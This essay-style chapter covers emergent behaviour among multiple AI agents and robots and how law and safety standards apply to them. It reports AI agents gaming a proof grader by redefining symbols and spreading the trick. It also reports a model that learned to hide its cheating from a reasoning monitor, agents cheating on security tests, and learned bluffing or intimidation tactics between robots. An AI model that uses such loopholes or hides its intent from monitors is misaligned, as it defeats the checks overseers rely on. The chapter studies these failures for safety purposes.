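In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues showed how two competent agents can fail as a pair. They trained two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different rules for letting an emergency vehicle pass. One learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Another model described images of traffic scenes, and the two trained copies then chose their actions. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

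The designers built in the incompatibility, so the 77.5% is not an estimate of how often real vehicles would clash. The result does show that testing each vehicle separately would miss the fault, because each follows a sound rule. The models also chose actions in words and did not control vehicles.

Hammond and colleagues note that agents today are usually developed and tested in isolation, and that most existing groups of agents work in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses, which avoid the most severe risks. This helps explain why so little harm from robots has been observed, but it gives little reassurance about places where several companies' robots will meet without a common controller.

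### A hundred agents and one loophole

Software agents without bodies provided a clear case of unforeseen group behaviour in 2026. Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents, all running on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could use a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. The study, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, appeared on 3 September, according to The Indian Express.

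Every agent had instructions not to cheat and a warning that the system would detect attempts to get round the checks. But only the automatic grader enforced the rule, according to Constantin (2026) in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. The agents solved 37 problems legitimately in 57 minutes. Then one of them, prover-theta, found that it could change what a symbol meant inside its proof, which made the theorem trivially true without changing its text. The grader's filter blocked four Lean commands, but not the one that redefines symbols.

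Every accepted proof went into the shared library, where other agents could read how the trick worked. Agents also described the trick to each other in private messages. Within about 27 minutes, they had used it to claim all 34 remaining problems.

Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, reports how the agents divided:

| Behaviour | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Used the loophole | 9% |
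| Followed the rules at first, then used it | 5% |
| Reported it or warned others | 24% |
| Remained unaware of it | 62% |

More agents reported the cheating than took part in it, without being told to. They checked suspicious proofs, filed bug reports and proposed a better grader. But the cheats took every remaining problem, because the reporters could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem, and nobody was reading the complaints as they came in. Some reporters also stopped working in protest, which left more problems for the cheats.

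The contest rules encouraged cheating because the grader permanently locked a problem once it accepted a proof. An honest agent could therefore lose hours of possible progress to a rival with a false proof. Kumari describes agents that began honestly but came to treat the grader's checks, rather than their instructions, as the real rules.

The cheats' tactic spread, but they did not form a coalition because they competed with one another for credit. A tactic could spread similarly among robots if a fleet pooled the recordings that earned the most reward. For example, if one robot discovered that nudging a rival off the dock counted as a successful delivery, the whole fleet might be doing it by the next software update.

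The researchers propose giving such groups graduated penalties and a say in their own rules. According to The Indian Express, they warn that agents deprived of legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, and recommend channels that people can monitor and audit. The experiment somewhat supports this, because the same channels carried both the trick and the warnings. But the researchers studied only one swarm, built on one model, and did not compare swarms with and without penalties or open channels.

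Outside such experiments, OpenAI's software agents cooperated to cheat on security tests and attacked the company Hugging Face in the process, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

### Penalties for unsporting driving

Racing drivers may compete for the same piece of track but may not simply push each other off it. Stewards decide who was to blame for a collision, under rules that leave a lot to judgement. Wurman and colleagues had to express this etiquette in numbers for Gran Turismo Sophy.

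They penalised the agent for any collision it was involved in, whoever caused it. They also added a penalty for hitting a car from behind, which grew with

(difference in speed)²

The penalty for a bump at 10 metres per second was 25 times the penalty for one at 2 metres per second. The agent still earned reward for progress along the track and for overtaking, so it had to weigh the benefit of moving into a gap in traffic against the risk of contact.

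With too little restraint, the agent caused collisions and the stewards penalized it, while too much restraint made it give up places it could have defended. Wurman and colleagues had this problem on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track used for the 24-hour race at Le Mans. When they only raised the penalty for collisions of any kind, the agent became very timid, so they added an extra penalty for collisions that were probably its own fault, such as swiping a car on a straight.

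A penalty based on fault lets the agent hold its line when a rival drives into it. But it depends on how the designers define fault, and an agent might learn to cause crashes that the definition blames on others, for instance by braking sharply in front of a rival so that the rival hits it from behind. A penalty for any collision makes this less attractive, because the agent loses reward even when the rival is blamed.

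In July 2021 a team of Sophy agents lost a series of races to four leading human players by 86 points to 70. In October an improved version won by 104 to 52, which shows that an agent trained under etiquette penalties could beat excellent drivers. The scores don't show how much the penalties contributed, because the researchers had changed several things in between, including the network and the training opponents.

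Geles and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their penalty for flying too close, though neither team penalised agents for intimidating a rival. If a rival brakes early enough to avoid a crash, no collision penalty applies. To discourage intimidation, designers would need to penalise something else, such as forcing another vehicle to brake hard. That might make an agent timid in a new way, since other vehicles sometimes brake hard for unrelated reasons.

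### Judging a message by the behaviour of its sender

Blumenkamp and Prorok restored their robot team's performance by retraining the team alongside the selfish agent that had learned to mislead it, but operators can't always retrain a fleet each time it meets a new deceptive agent. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) proposes a filter that works after training. Each agent models how the others behave and checks whether a sender is acting cooperatively before accepting its messages.

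The idea is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose 5% of the robots in a warehouse are hostile. Robot A reports that an aisle is clear but takes a detour round it. Honest robots do this 10% of the time, perhaps because they have another errand, and hostile robots do it 50% of the time. Each such mismatch multiplies the odds that A is hostile:

new odds = old odds × (0.50 / 0.10)

After one mismatch, the probability that A is hostile rises from 5% to 21%. After two, it is 57%, and B might reasonably stop listening to A.

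At that threshold, however, about four in ten of the robots B ignores would be honest ones that happened to take two detours. B could wait for a third mismatch, but it would act on more false messages in the meantime.

Piazza and Behzadan report that their filter was effective in a simulated benchmark for cooperative learning. Conditions in a busy warehouse are very different, because robots there see only part of what a sender does. A harder test would let the hostile agent keep learning while the filter is in use. The agent could then behave well until a lie would gain it a lot, much as the programmed negotiator of Kramár and colleagues did in Diplomacy, even against players that punished betrayal.

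### Does penalising visible deception remove it?

In the dock game, making displays harder for every robot led rivals to challenge less often, but a third of displays were still bluffs. Fining only the bluffers has the same effect. If the operator monitors the dock and fines average 1 point per bluff, rivals challenge one display in three instead of two in three. This halves the number of fights, but rivals are no better off because they give way to more bluffs. Weak robots stop bluffing only when the average fine exceeds 2, the full value of the dock.

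Even a large fine may only change how robots bluff. Suppose the fine is 5 and the monitor detects an ordinary bluff half the time. The average fine per bluff is 2.5, so ordinary bluffs disappear. But suppose weak robots can learn a smoother approach that the monitor detects only one time in ten and that rivals cannot tell from an honest display. The average fine for this bluff is 0.5, so robots learn to use it, and a third of displays are bluffs again. The operator's records would still show far fewer violations.

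Chen, Fang and colleagues make the stronger claim in their survey that attempts to suppress deception act as a selection pressure that leads AI systems to deceive more covertly. In the dock game, this happens only if a less visible bluff exists, agents can discover it in training, and it still earns more than honesty. The survey draws mainly on language models and does not test the claim on robots.

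Some direct evidence comes from language models. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and penalised it for planning to cheat. The first model then learned to cheat without mentioning the plan, which made the cheating harder to detect.

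In DeepMind's swarm, the filter on four commands likewise did not stop an agent from finding a fifth. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their simulated runner to withstand an opponent lying on the ground, new opponents learned to trip it instead. None of these cases involved penalizing a physical robot for deception, but they suggest that a drop in detected deception is poor evidence that agents are deceiving less, unless someone also looks for new forms of it.

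It may be better to remove the reward for misleading others. If the dock measured each robot's battery and assigned the next turn, a robot would gain nothing by displaying strength, even if the monitor missed it. Chen, Fang and colleagues recommend better objectives of this general kind, along with limits on what a system can do. A robot could still try to make its battery look emptier than it is, so the designers would also have to protect the measurement.

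### What law and standards require

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery is set to replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It includes specific rules for machines whose behaviour changes through learning, which it calls "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Manufacturers must design the control system so that such a machine stays within its defined task and movement space, and so that people can correct it at any time to keep it safe. The control system must also record data on safety-related decisions. If machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must assess the product before sale.

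These rules limit where a robot acts and for what purpose, and most of the tactics at the dock would stay within those limits. A delivery robot that feints left and cuts right is still in its aisle and doing its job. The manufacturer must also assess foreseeable hazards that could arise from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. A bluff is hardly an intended evolution, but after the experiments with drones and simulated robots, a manufacturer that trains competing machines together would find it hard to argue that blocking was unforeseeable.

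The timing of the learning may also matter. The racing drones learned in simulation, and their policies did not change afterwards. A robot delivered with a fixed policy like theirs might not count as "self-evolving", even though nobody wrote its tactics by hand.

Robot manufacturers must take account of psychological stress caused by interaction with the machine, as well as the risk of contact. A robot that intimidates workers by habitually driving at them until they jump aside could therefore be a problem even if it never touches anyone.

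Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems. The ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones that materially distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The distortion may be the system's objective or its effect, and according to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. A learned tactic is therefore not automatically exempt, though it is debatable whether "purposefully" covers a tactic that nobody chose. The ban also doesn't cover a robot that only makes someone lose their turn in a corridor, because that isn't significant harm.

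Robot safety standards concentrate on contact and distance. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, came out in a revised version in 2025. It includes limits on the force with which a robot may touch a person and a method for calculating how far away it must stop. In simplified form, the distance is

what the person covers before the robot stops + what the robot covers before it stops + a margin for error

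If a person and a robot move towards each other at 1.6 and 1 metres per second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake evenly, the person covers 0.8 metres and the robot 0.3 before the robot stops. The robot therefore has to begin stopping at least 1.1 metres away, plus the margin. Other standards cover personal care robots (ISO 13482) and driverless industrial trucks (ISO 3691-4). These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

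Such limits work whatever tactic the robot has learned. A separate safety system that stops the robot at 1.1 metres will do so whether or not the robot is bluffing. It does not determine who then gives way, and a person who knows the rule can delay a robot by standing in front of it.

None of these laws and standards seems to contain a rule on how robots may treat one another. The AI Act's ban protects people. The Machinery Regulation also mainly protects people, but where appropriate it covers damage to property, which could include another company's robot. The regulation treats several machines as one product if someone arranges and controls them to work as a whole, so a single operator's fleet might need a joint risk assessment, but robots from competing companies that only share a corridor would not.

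It would be difficult to determine who is responsible for an accident between such robots. Geles and colleagues suggest inspecting how a policy assesses risk by mapping the values assigned to different drone positions. But the network that produces these maps only guides training, and a different network flies the drone, so the maps alone are not enough to explain why a drone made a particular move.

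Safety systems may give robots a new way to make each other yield. Suppose robot B stops whenever anything comes within a metre. Robot A, rewarded only for charging, could learn to drive close to B near the charging dock, making it stop, and then dock first. Both robots might pass their safety tests, because B would stop as required and A would never touch it. Nobody seems to have tested whether learning robots discover this tactic, but a trial would need only two robots, one dock and a policy that is still learning.
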